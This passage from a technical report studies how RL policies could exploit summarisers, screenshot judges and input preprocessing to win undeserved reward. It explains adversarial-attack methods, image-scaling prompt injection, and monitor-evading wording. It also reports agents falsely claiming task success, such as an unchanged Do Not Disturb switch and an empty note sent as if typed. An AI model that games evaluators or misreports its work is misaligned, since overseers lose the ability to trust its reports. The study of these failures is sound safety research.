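Real summarisers usually report whatever seems most important. This helps the evaluator notice faults, because faults often leave conspicuous traces, such as an error message or a failed test. If there are three faulty steps and each independently has an 80% chance of appearing in the summary, the summary omits all three less than 1% of the time.

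How salient an action is to a summariser depends partly on how it is described, and the policy writes much of that description. If a policy deletes a failing test, the summariser is more likely to report it when the policy writes "test failed, so I deleted it" than when it writes "tidied up the test file".

| Chance that each faulty step appears in the summary | Chance that the summary misses all three |
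|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 2% | 94% |

If blander wording cut each step's chance of being selected from 80% to 10%, the summary would be no better than a random selection, and at 2% it would be much worse. Like the answer checker that accepted a certain phrase, a salience-based summariser can therefore do well in an initial audit and then get worse as training changes the policy's wording.

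A summariser's instructions can limit this influence. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to condense coding agents' logs into four fields: the task's goal, the context the agent explored, its edits and an overview of its path. They instruct the model to describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. This should make an agent's claim of success less likely to reach the summary, though none of the four fields is specifically for failures or skipped checks. They use the summaries to estimate benchmark scores from a small sample of tasks, not as a training reward.

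### Scoring from a running summary

Some evaluators work from a summary that changes as the task proceeds. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) trained *PRInTS*, a 4-billion-parameter model that guides agents searching for information. At each point, the agent proposes four next steps and takes the one PRInTS scores highest.

The score predicts how much a step improves the agent's chance of reaching the correct answer. To create training examples, Lee and colleagues had a model finish the task several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. If two of eight attempts from before the step succeeded and six of eight from after it did, the step raised the success rate by 50 percentage points.

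PRInTS also writes the summary that it uses for scoring. Let q be the question, h the summary, o a tool's response, s the agent's reasoning and a its tool call. Then

score of step t = f(q, hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

new summary hₜ = g(q, hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

Neither formula includes the older steps except through the previous summary. If the summary after step 3 omits a detail, that detail cannot affect any later score unless the agent or a tool repeats it. Small losses also accumulate. If each update had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 updates.

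*MaxIM* (2026), a method for training summarisers of this kind, treats early omissions as irreversible. It therefore scores each summary partly by the rewards from later turns, so that omitting something important early lowers the score.

*SUMONE* (2026) instead rewards a summariser when another model can use the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the record, and penalises length. This discourages large omissions, but the reconstruction score is an average over all the hidden parts. If each of 200 steps counted equally, three faulty ones would contribute only 1.5% of the score, so a summariser could leave them out and lose little reward.

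Despite these risks, PRInTS worked better with summaries than with the full record. Lee and colleagues varied how much context PRInTS saw while it guided an agent based on Qwen3-32B, and measured the agent's average accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Context given to PRInTS | Agent's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 42.2% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
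| Full record | 39.5% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

They attribute the weak result for the full record to irrelevant material that distracts the scorer. On one of the three sets, the last two steps gave higher accuracy than the summary, 61.0% against 58.7%.

Nobody had trained these agents to score well with PRInTS, so they had not learned to exploit its omissions. Selecting from too many candidates still hurt performance. On one set of questions, choosing among eight possible steps instead of taking the only one proposed raised accuracy by 8.9 points, but performance declined with sixteen. Lee and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more steps that merely look informative. PRInTS sometimes scored these above a step that gave the correct answer, and the agent kept searching until it reached its step limit. The scorer may have contributed more to the decline than the summary did,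 but the result shows that even mild selection can pick out steps that an evaluator overrates.

### What do judges gain from seeing more?

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how judgments change when a model sees more of an agent's record. The results indicate what a judge can lose when part of the record is missing, though the paper did not test summaries. Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "take mug". A judge scored each action from 0 to 1 for whether it had helped achieve the goal.

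Liu and colleagues had a judge score 2,849 actions from 167 runs, showing it more of the record each time. The judge first saw the record only up to the action being scored, then also the action's immediate result, and then 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the remaining record. The actions within each run were ranked by score. For a judge called JEV, adding the immediate result moved an action by an average of 1.95 places from its original rank. With the full record, the average shift was 3.30 places. These shifts don't measure whether the rankings became more accurate.

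In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It first put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back.

| What JEV saw | Score for putting the cold mug away | Score for opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Record up to the action | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Immediate result added | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 25% of the remaining record added | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Full record | 0.60 | 0.76 |

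Seeing the immediate result pushed both scores in the wrong direction, and only later events showed why opening the microwave mattered. A running summary could have the same problem, because it has to discard details before anyone knows which ones will matter. A summariser with JEV's early preferences might keep the premature placement and omit that the microwave was opened.

The judge's scores also depended on the question it was asked. Across 462 runs with the full record visible, when the judge was asked whether each action had helped, actions that completed part of the task scored an average of 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, the gap was only 0.05, because every action in a run leads to the same final outcome.

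Liu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, adding JEV's scores to the usual reward for completing the task. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| What JEV saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Record up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
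| Record up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Full record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Full record | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Seeing the full record raised success by nearly five points in both environments when JEV judged whether each action had helped, but lowered it by almost ten points on ALFWorld when JEV judged whether the task would succeed. Liu and colleagues evaluated each trained policy three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Each attempt at a task had at most 30 actions, so a judge could easily read the whole record. Summaries are more useful on much longer tasks, which the study didn't cover.

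More information doesn't always improve training. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared five sources of feedback in the same two environments, ranging from the immediate response to an action to the rest of the run or a successful example. Feedback closely tied to an action worked better than indiscriminate use of longer context, much as a good selection worked better than a larger record in PRInTS. But in this method the task reward alone determined whether training encouraged or discouraged an action, and the feedback mainly adjusted how strongly. A policy would therefore have had little to gain by making the feedback misleading.

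### Does training on summaries teach omission?

A literature search found no experiment that trains a policy on scores computed from summaries of its own runs, though one may exist. Lee and colleagues left using PRInTS as a training reward to future work because of the computation it would require.

Two methods, both called ReSum, come close to having an evaluator that reads a summary. *ReSum* (2025) trains a search agent whose history is periodically condensed into a summary. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a misleading summary can hurt the agent's performance but can't mislead the evaluator. *ReSum* (2026) gives a model an extra reward of 0.2 for each summary it chooses to write, whether or not its answer is correct. To keep this bonus from encouraging bad work, the method also compares the overall returns of attempts with and without summaries. The bonus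 could encourage unnecessary summaries, but it doesn't depend on what they leave out.

The claim that training on summaries would teach omission is therefore an inference, but it is a fairly strong one when the policy writes its own report and the evaluator sees nothing else. Agents already leave skipped files and deleted tests out of their reports, so training would have many such reports to reinforce, and admitting a failure would usually lower the score. An independent check of the final result would weaken the incentive to omit any failure that the check can detect.

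With a separate summariser, the policy would have to discover wording or actions that keep its faults out of the summary. This is harder, but agents have learned to do something similar in training. In the experiment with a forbidden answer tool, they found wording that a fixed monitor accepted even though the monitor had the full record. A summariser might be easier to get past, since it would omit most of the steps in that record anyway.

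## What do adversarial attacks on input preprocessing show?

Training finds gaps in an intermediary by trial and error, whereas security researchers look for them deliberately. For years, they have attacked the steps that prepare an image for a classifier, and have tried again whenever someone proposed a better defence. Their results are more systematic than the scattered reports from training runs, although an attacker and a policy search in different ways.

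### One image at two sizes

Many image classifiers accept only one size of input, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program first shrinks anything larger. In an image-scaling attack, someone alters a large image so that, for example, it looks like a normal picture of a cat at full size but becomes a picture of a dog when the program shrinks it. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the cause to shrinking algorithms that use only a small share of the pixels.

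The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and drops the rest. When it shrinks an image by a factor of four in each direction, it keeps 1 pixel in 16, and the other 15 have no effect on what the classifier receives. An attacker can therefore determine the whole small image by changing only the kept pixels, leaving about 94% of the large image untouched.

Other algorithms take a weighted average over a small window around each sampling point. If the image shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the window is σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that can affect the result is at most

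(σ/β)²

The table applies this bound to algorithms in the software libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined.

| Algorithm | Window width σ | Share used when shrinking by 4 | Share used when shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | All | 1/4 |
| Area scaling | Same as β | All | All |

Whoever supplies the image can also raise β by supplying a larger one. Image size is therefore a policy-controlled setting here, like the viewBox that policies set in their SVG files. The unused pixels are a case of information loss, and the picture that appears only after shrinking is an artefact.

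The underlying effect is called aliasing. It also makes wheels appear to turn backwards on film, because the camera takes too few pictures per turn to show the real motion. Shrinking an ordinary photograph causes only mild aliasing, but an attacker can choose the false pattern that shrinking produces.

Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, which use fixed windows, most of the images went unnoticed once the shrinking factor exceeded 5. Pillow widens the window as the factor grows, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Attacks on its bilinear and bicubic scaling still changed what the classifier received, but people always spotted the hidden picture in the full-size image.

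### Why anti-aliasing helps

Anti-aliasing averages over a wider area before or during shrinking, so every pixel contributes a little. If 16 pixels count equally, changing one from black to white moves the result by only 1/16 of the full range. To turn a black result white, an attacker has to change all 16, which makes the hidden picture visible in the large image.

In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) measured the difference with 1,000 images, each with a small picture hidden in a large one. The table shows how often a classifier's top answer matched the small picture and how often it matched the large one.

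| Shrinking method | Images | Matched the visible picture | Matched the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow default | Clean | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| TensorFlow default | Attacked | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| With anti-aliasing | Clean | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| With anti-aliasing | Attacked | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Under the default setting, the classifier identified the hidden pictures about as well as it identified clean ones. Anti-aliasing reduced its accuracy on the hidden pictures to chance. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points, probably because it blurs them slightly. Lohn also notes that anti-aliasing can be orders of magnitude slower on large images.

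The attack depended on the exact size of the small image. A second classifier, which took 224-by-224-pixel images instead of 299-by-299, never identified the hidden picture. Its accuracy on the visible picture still fell from 71% to 34%, because stray pixels from the hidden one ended up in its input. Testing a pipeline at one image size is therefore little guide to how it behaves at another.

Deployed products have the same weakness. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that looked harmless to the user but contained written instructions once a product had shrunk them for its model. The company demonstrated the attack on several Google products and on the AI service Genspark. In one case, an assistant that could use tools without asking for confirmation sent a user's calendar data to an attacker.

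Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing the user the image that the model receives. One of the affected products displayed the full-size image, so even a careful user could not notice the problem. Engineers who review a training run by looking at full-size outputs would also miss such a problem if the evaluator scores shrunken versions.

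The company also advises against relying on the least vulnerable shrinking algorithm, whereas Lohn considers anti-aliasing a nearly complete defense against the attack he tested. They may disagree partly because Lohn's attack had to replace one picture with another convincingly enough to fool a classifier, while a short instruction only has to be legible.

### Detection under adaptive attack

A detector can look for traces of the attack before the program shrinks the image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared two approaches. One looks for the regular grid of altered pixels, whose spacing the defender can calculate. The other checks how much the image changes when the detector either shrinks and re-enlarges it or repairs the suspicious pixels from their neighbours.

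Looking for the grid worked best against attackers who did not take the detector into account. Two versions of this method classified at least 99.9% of images correctly when the attack replaced the whole image, and 81% and 90% when it added only a small patch.

The researchers then used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Disguising the grid cut the accuracy of one version of the defence to 62%, and more than 99% of the attack images still produced the intended result. Attacks on the other version cut its accuracy to 63%, but their success rate also fell, from 100% to 84%, and the images lost brightness and contrast. When the attack added only a small patch, its success rate didn't fall.

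They expect the comparison method to hold up better because enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small one. A hidden picture that appears after shrinking should therefore still be there after enlarging. This is a good argument, but they did not test it with an adaptive attack. They also warn that dividing an image into patches, which the method needs to find small changes, could create a new weakness.

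*Adversarial Preprocessing* had already proposed repairing the vulnerable pixels before shrinking the image, for example by replacing each with the median of its neighbours. Quiring and colleagues reported that this defence prevented all variants of the attack, including adaptive ones. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, however, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) got past it and three detection methods by hiding a slight disturbance, just enough to make the classifier err, rather than a whole picture. Of the five defences they tested, only a filter that replaced pixels at random withstood the attack.

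The two results are compatible. The median filter stops an attacker from substituting one picture for another, but the shrinking step still helps an attacker who only needs to push an image across the classifier's decision boundary. A policy also doesn't need full control over what the evaluator sees, since training can reinforce behavior that earns even a small undeserved increase in score.

### Transformations as a shield

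Adversarial examples predate image-scaling attacks. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, such as a photograph altered with what looks like faint noise. Because these changes are fragile, several researchers tried to destroy them by transforming each image before classification.

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations as defences: cropping and resizing, using fewer colour levels, JPEG compression, rebuilding the image from a random sample of its pixels, and rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. Without a defence, most attacks succeeded nearly every time. Averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops restored the right answer for 40% to 60% of attacked images, when at most 76% was possible. The best defences stopped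 60% of attacks by someone who knew the classifier and 90% by someone who didn't.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues argued that knowing about it would not help attackers much, because the strongest transformations were random and had no usable gradient. The gradient describes how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest, and the standard attacks follow it in many small steps.

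Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested that argument on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the classifier's errors in place but broke the method for finding them. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

A transformation can break the gradient by rounding. Suppose it rounds pixel values to the nearest whole number, so that 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the result, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker gets no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues solved this with backward-pass approximation. The attack applies the real transformation T when it computes the classifier's answer f(T(x)), but when it works out how to change the image, it pretends that T left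 the image alone:

∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = T(x)

This works because a useful defence must leave the image looking much the same, so T(x) is close to x. The direction is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter little over many steps. When a transformation changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker can use a smooth imitation of the transformation instead.

A random transformation causes a different difficulty, because the best change for one random crop may be useless for the next. The remedy is called expectation over transformation. The attacker draws many random transformations t, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average:

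∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here E means the average over t. The resulting image fools the classifier under most of the transformations the defence might pick, so the defender gains little by keeping the choice secret.

The table compares each defence's accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation with its accuracy under the new attacks. The data and attack limits differ between defences, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

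| Transformation before the classifier | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image from pixels or patches, by Guo and colleagues | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Encoding each pixel as a series of on–off values | 50% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

An attack on the resizing defence needed only a sample of the defence's random choices, although the paper that proposed the defence had dismissed an attack over many of them as "computationally impossible".

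The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. In this report's terms, they improved the evaluator R and left T unchanged. The better of them still had 47% accuracy under attack. Adding the on–off encoding to this kind of training made the result worse. Accuracy appeared to reach 80% but was 30% under the new attack. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the classifier never learned to withstand strong ones.

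They also list signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. One sign is that attacks using only the classifier's answers do better than attacks with full access to its workings. Full access can't hurt an attacker, so this result means the gradient is misleading and the weakness is still there. Reinforcement learning also works from answers alone, so this sign is especially relevant to it.

### Random preprocessing

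Later defences used more randomness, on the theory that attackers would have to do much more averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that attackers had not needed expectation over transformation to break most of these defences. They repeated attacks on five random defences using a single random draw at each step, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, needing only smaller steps or more of them. Because each step used a fresh draw, the attack averaged over the randomness across steps.

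Averaging did help attacks when there was enough randomness. Against strong random noise, attacks using the same total computation succeeded on 40.3% of images with explicit averaging and 34.8% without it. But that much randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so designers usually retrain it on transformed ones. The classifier then learns to give the same answer whatever the transformation, so the transformation can no longer disrupt an attack.

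Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier reports the sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, which shifts the inputs off centre. If an attacker can move any input by 0.5, the paper's formulas give the following results.

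| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The proof uses the middle column as its measure of robustness, and the random shift improves it. But multiplying that column by the accuracy without an attack gives the last column, which the shift makes worse. The shift had already caused errors on many of the inputs that an attacker could have flipped, which left fewer correct answers to attack. Retraining and voting remove those errors, and the apparent robustness disappears too.

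The same pattern appeared with real photographs. A defence that combined up to six random transformations resisted many attacks but made the classifier less accurate. Retraining the classifier raised its accuracy above 90%, but the attacks then succeeded nearly every time. Gao and colleagues conclude that random preprocessing mainly hinders attackers who know little about the transformations or can make only a few queries.

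### A large drop against the wrong attack

Evaluations still often use attacks that don't account for the transformation. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that predict where to click on a screenshot. They had full access to the models and changed each screenshot slightly. An untargeted attack succeeded if the click missed the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeded only if the click landed on a particular wrong one. They then compressed or blurred the finished attack images to see how many still worked.

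| Step before the model | OS-Atlas, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, untargeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 44.9% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| JPEG compression | 19.6% | 4.6% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Blur | 20.9% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

Ran and Zhao optimised the attack without compression or blur, so the results in this table show only that the original disturbances were fragile. Someone who included compression in the search might still find sturdier ones. Ran and Zhao therefore warn against concluding that JPEG compression mostly solves the problem.

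Such a search would probably do better. Guo and colleagues used JPEG compression at the same quality setting, 75 out of 100, and Athalye and colleagues got past it by approximating the backward pass. Blur is even easier to attack because it is a smooth average with an exact gradient. Nobody has yet measured how far an adaptive attack would restore the success rates of *MissClick*, so the true success rate against a defended model is unknown.

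Compression also causes errors without any attack. It reduced OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, so at least 6% of the tasks the model had got right became failures. Some of the remaining 19.6% of untargeted successes may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

Adding compression to a training pipeline is closer to the adaptive case, because every score the policy receives already reflects the compression. Any exploit that training reinforces must therefore work despite the compression.

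### Why training needs no gradient through the intermediary

The standard rule for updating a policy shows this directly. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y. Its average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(T(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, which change the probabilities π(y) but not the score of any particular output. The gradient with respect to those parameters is therefore

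∇J = Σ R(T(y)) ∇π(y)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

∇J = E[R(T(y)) ∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, the training program samples outputs, obtains their scores and makes each output more or less likely according to its score. The intermediary T appears only inside R(T(y)), which the program uses as a single number. The update never differentiates through T, so T can round, crop, compress, call a web browser or run code that nobody on the team has read.

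A gradient attack on a classifier changes the image x, so it needs the derivative of f(T(x)) with respect to x, which obfuscated gradients hide. A policy update needs only the derivative of log π(y), which doesn't involve the transformation T. A non-differentiable T therefore doesn't prevent training, even if it defeats every standard gradient attack.

An attacker can also start without knowing T. The attackers in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* saw only the classifier's final label for each image. They worked out the shrinking algorithm by trying the possibilities, and could reuse that knowledge because deployed systems rarely change the algorithm. A policy doesn't need to identify the algorithm, because if outputs with a certain feature score well, training makes that feature more common, whether or not anything in the policy represents the reason.

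Random intermediaries fit into the same formula. If the pipeline draws a new transformation t for each attempt, the update becomes

∇J = E[R(t(y)) ∇log π(y)]

with the average now taken over both y and t. Training thus performs its own version of expectation over transformation, without anyone having designed an attack. As with summaries that report random steps, an exploit that fails under most of the random views can still win if honest attempts at a hard task score even less on average. Randomised views can still serve as a repair, but only if they push the exploit's average below that of honest work.

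Nor are queries scarce. The SVG-writing policies of Rodriguez and colleagues made about a million scored attempts in one run.

### How far does the analogy hold?

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier looks for the worst case on each image separately. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting results the same way, counting an image as broken if any of several attacks succeeds on it. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the correct figure to report is zero.

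Training maximises a policy's average score over many tasks, so it reinforces an exploit that works on most tasks far more than one that works on one picture in ten thousand, which adds almost nothing to the average. The policy sees each task before it answers, so it could learn one trick for charts and another for photographs, but it would have to discover both and learn when each applies. Attack research can therefore make a pipeline look more dangerous for training than it is, because it counts rare weaknesses that a policy would gain little from learning to exploit.

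Exploration is a stricter limit. Consider a policy that chooses between an honest output and an exploit, and let p be the probability of the exploit. If a single parameter θ sets the odds, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the policy gradient is

p(1 − p)(R_exploit − R_honest)

The size of the push depends on both p and the difference in scores. At p = 0.01, the push is about 1% of that difference, and at p = one in a billion, it is about a billionth. In practice, a policy with the smaller p would probably never sample the exploit in a million attempts, so the exploit's high score would not affect training.

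An attacker with a gradient can follow it towards outputs that nobody has tried. An image-scaling attack may require tens of thousands of pixels to take particular values. A policy would be very unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, though it might get there gradually if partial versions scored slightly better than none. The exploits that policies have found in renderers and parsers tend to be much simpler, such as a tiny declared image size, a caption written into the picture or a favoured opening word. A policy can produce any of these in a few tokens.

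The KL penalty adds a further limit. At the optimum of the penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of an exploit against an honest output by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the exploit's advantage in score and β is the strength of the penalty. If an exploit starts a billion times less likely than an honest output and scores 0.5 higher, then with β at 0.05 the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the exploit remains very rare. The two would become equally likely only if β fell to about 0.024, since e^(0.5/0.024) is roughly a billion. If the exploit starts at one in a hundred, β = 0.05 is far too weak to keep it rare. The penalty therefore protects better against elaborate exploits, which start out rarer, than against simple ones.

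A policy has more freedom over its output than an attacker has in most studies of adversarial examples. These studies usually allow only slight changes to an existing image, because a person is supposed to overlook them. *MissClick*, for instance, limited each colour value to a change of 16 on a scale of 255. A policy writes its entire output, so it can produce something that looks absurd at full size if the evaluator never sees it that way. A blank page or a one-pixel drawing would be far outside the studies' limits. If a strong adaptive attack fails within those limits, the result rules out only subtle exploits, and crude ones need separate tests.

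## What does this mean for judging agents that act through screens and tools?

An agent that operates a computer can mislead a judge without a carefully altered image, because an ordinary screen doesn't show most of what the agent can change. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a failure wasn't visible on the screen. A user asked the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb mode, which silences notifications, on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel and tried to click the switch. The panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop, with nothing to indicate whether the click had worked. The agent reported success, but the switch was still off.

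### From a click to a verdict

Several steps lie between the agent's choice of action and the judge's score, and each can fail while the others work.

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the screen and picks an action | It misreads the screen | It never clicks a filter because it takes the filter to be on already |
| The command changes the machine | The click misses or comes too late | The panel closes and Do Not Disturb stays off |
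| The display reflects the change | The window is out of date, or never shows this kind of change | A spreadsheet file changes but the open window doesn't refresh |
| The record captures the display | The judge gets only some of the images | A judge sees the last 15 screenshots of a longer run |
| The judge interprets the record | It draws the wrong conclusion | It takes visible playback controls to mean that a video isn't full screen |

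The intermediary T covers the display and the record. The steps before these determine what the agent did, and the evaluator R performs the last step.

The filter example comes from *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026), which tested an agent on working copies of commercial websites. On a job site, the agent stated in its reasoning that the filter for remote work was enabled when it was not. On another site, it pressed Send on an empty note that it claimed to have typed. Sahu and Pandey ignored the agent's transcript and graded each run from the site's database and a log of changes. This also exposed runs in which the agent placed the correct order and then a second one. A screenshot of the first confirmation page would have looked like success. They ran each task only six times, so the examples are more informative than the rates.

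Comparing the screen before and after each action can help locate a failure. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trained a model to make this comparison and label each action as a success, an action with no effect, a click on the wrong target, a page error or a timeout. The method works only if the effect is visible. Some of the training examples of "no effect" were pairs of nearly identical screenshots, so the model could easily give that label to a keyboard shortcut that successfully saved a file.

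### What judges miss when they see only screenshots

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, built a benchmark of 321 recorded runs on Ubuntu desktops. By their count, a judge could typically assess only 40 of the tasks from the interface. Another 192 required opening a file the agent had produced, and 89 required reading a setting or other hidden state. They tested four existing judges that work from screenshots and their own verifier, which can inspect the machine after the agent has finished. The table leaves out WebRL, which was designed for web tasks and accepted only one run.

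| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI (screenshots) | 67.6% | 76 of 171 | 28 of 150 |
| DigiRL (screenshots) | 78.5% | 61 of 171 | 8 of 150 |
| DistRL (screenshots) | 78.8% | 59 of 171 | 9 of 150 |
| Interactive verifier with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 34 of 152 | 8 of 169 |

The screenshot judges mostly erred by rejecting good work. In one run, the agent had to copy a column of customer numbers and pad each to seven digits. It did so with a command that edited the spreadsheet file, but the open window kept showing the old contents. A screenshot judge scored the run 0 out of 1. The interactive verifier read the file and found the right values, such as 0000076 for 76.

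In another run, the user wanted the video player VLC to hide its controls and keep them hidden after a restart. The final screenshot showed the controls hidden but couldn't show whether VLC had saved the setting. The screenshot judge gave the run 0.75, and a run needed more than 0.8 to count as a success. The verifier found the saved setting in a configuration file.

False rejections like these can distort training. If a judge never credits edits made from the command line, training will favour slower methods that leave a visible trace.

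The number of failures accepted matters more for reward hacking, and it barely changed. The interactive verifier accepted eight failures, the same number as DigiRL. Its advantage on this benchmark came almost entirely from recognising more of the real successes.

The totals in the table differ, possibly because inspecting a run can alter the machine. Shi and colleagues replayed each run, let the verifier inspect the result, and then ran the script that determined the correct label. With the screenshot judges, 171 runs counted as successes, but with the interactive verifier, 152 did. Imperfect replays and unstable software may account for some of the difference, but the verifier's own clicks and commands may also have spoiled some successful runs. The accuracy figures are therefore based on slightly different sets of labels.

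### How verifiers inspect the machine

Shi and colleagues' verifier turns the request into conditions, such as "the file exists" or "the setting has this value", and checks each one with shell commands, tools that open documents, or its own mouse and keyboard actions. With GPT-5.5, 83% of its tool calls were shell commands. The verifier must find explicit evidence to count a condition as satisfied, and the reward is the share of satisfied conditions. A run succeeds if its reward is above 0.8, so it must satisfy every condition when there are five but can miss one when there are six.

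Cui and colleagues designed their verifier, VAGEN, to start with the evidence that takes the least effort to check. A separate model first condenses the agent's text into a list of operations, leaving out the agent's plans and intentions. VAGEN reads this list and the final screenshot, and looks at earlier screenshots only if these are inconclusive. If the earlier screenshots are also inconclusive, it runs commands or operates the interface. In the Do Not Disturb run, VAGEN found the old screenshots inconclusive, opened the wrong menu, backed out, and then found the switch still off, which it confirmed with shell commands.

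A policy can exploit a verifier that can stop early. If the final screen and the list of operations look convincing enough, VAGEN never queries the machine and judges that run as a screenshot judge would.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a model to decide when to stop. Their judge writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, which training leaves unchanged, investigates the unresolved ones through the interface, in at most two rounds of 15 steps. The judge's training reward depends on whether its verdict was right and whether it asked for an inspection:

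| Verdict | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

A verdict that stays unresolved earns −1.0.

These numbers imply a threshold. Let c be the chance that a verdict from the screenshots alone is correct. Stopping immediately earns, on average,

1.0c − 0.7(1 − c) = 1.7c − 0.7

An inspection that always revealed the truth would earn 0.7. Stopping earns more when 1.7c − 0.7 > 0.7, or c is above about 82%. An inspection that sometimes fails is worth less, which lowers the threshold. Training on this reward therefore encourages the judge to skip the inspection even when a verdict based on the screenshots alone has a nearly one in five chance of being wrong.

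### Does the reported rise to 92.9% hold up?

The best-known result for this kind of verifier is VAGEN's 92.9% accuracy on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 84.7% for FullTrajEval, the best judge that cannot interact with the machine. Both judged runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures are correct, but the size of the improvement depends on which judge is the baseline and on who supplied the labels. ProRe, an earlier verifier that can interact with the machine, had already reached 87.3%.

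| Judge | Accuracy by the benchmark's scripts | Accuracy by human labels | Accepted runs that really succeeded | The same share for a weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval (no interaction) | 78.1% | 84.7% | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.2% |
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |

The last two columns also use human labels. The gain over FullTrajEval is 8.2 points with those labels, but 5.0 with the scripts' labels. Cui and colleagues found that the scripts had rejected some valid solutions, so a verifier that accepted them was marked wrong. Two annotators independently reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 were successes. The team also reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. These reviews are a good reason to prefer the human labels, though Cui and colleagues don't specify whether the annotators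 inspected the machines or only the recordings.

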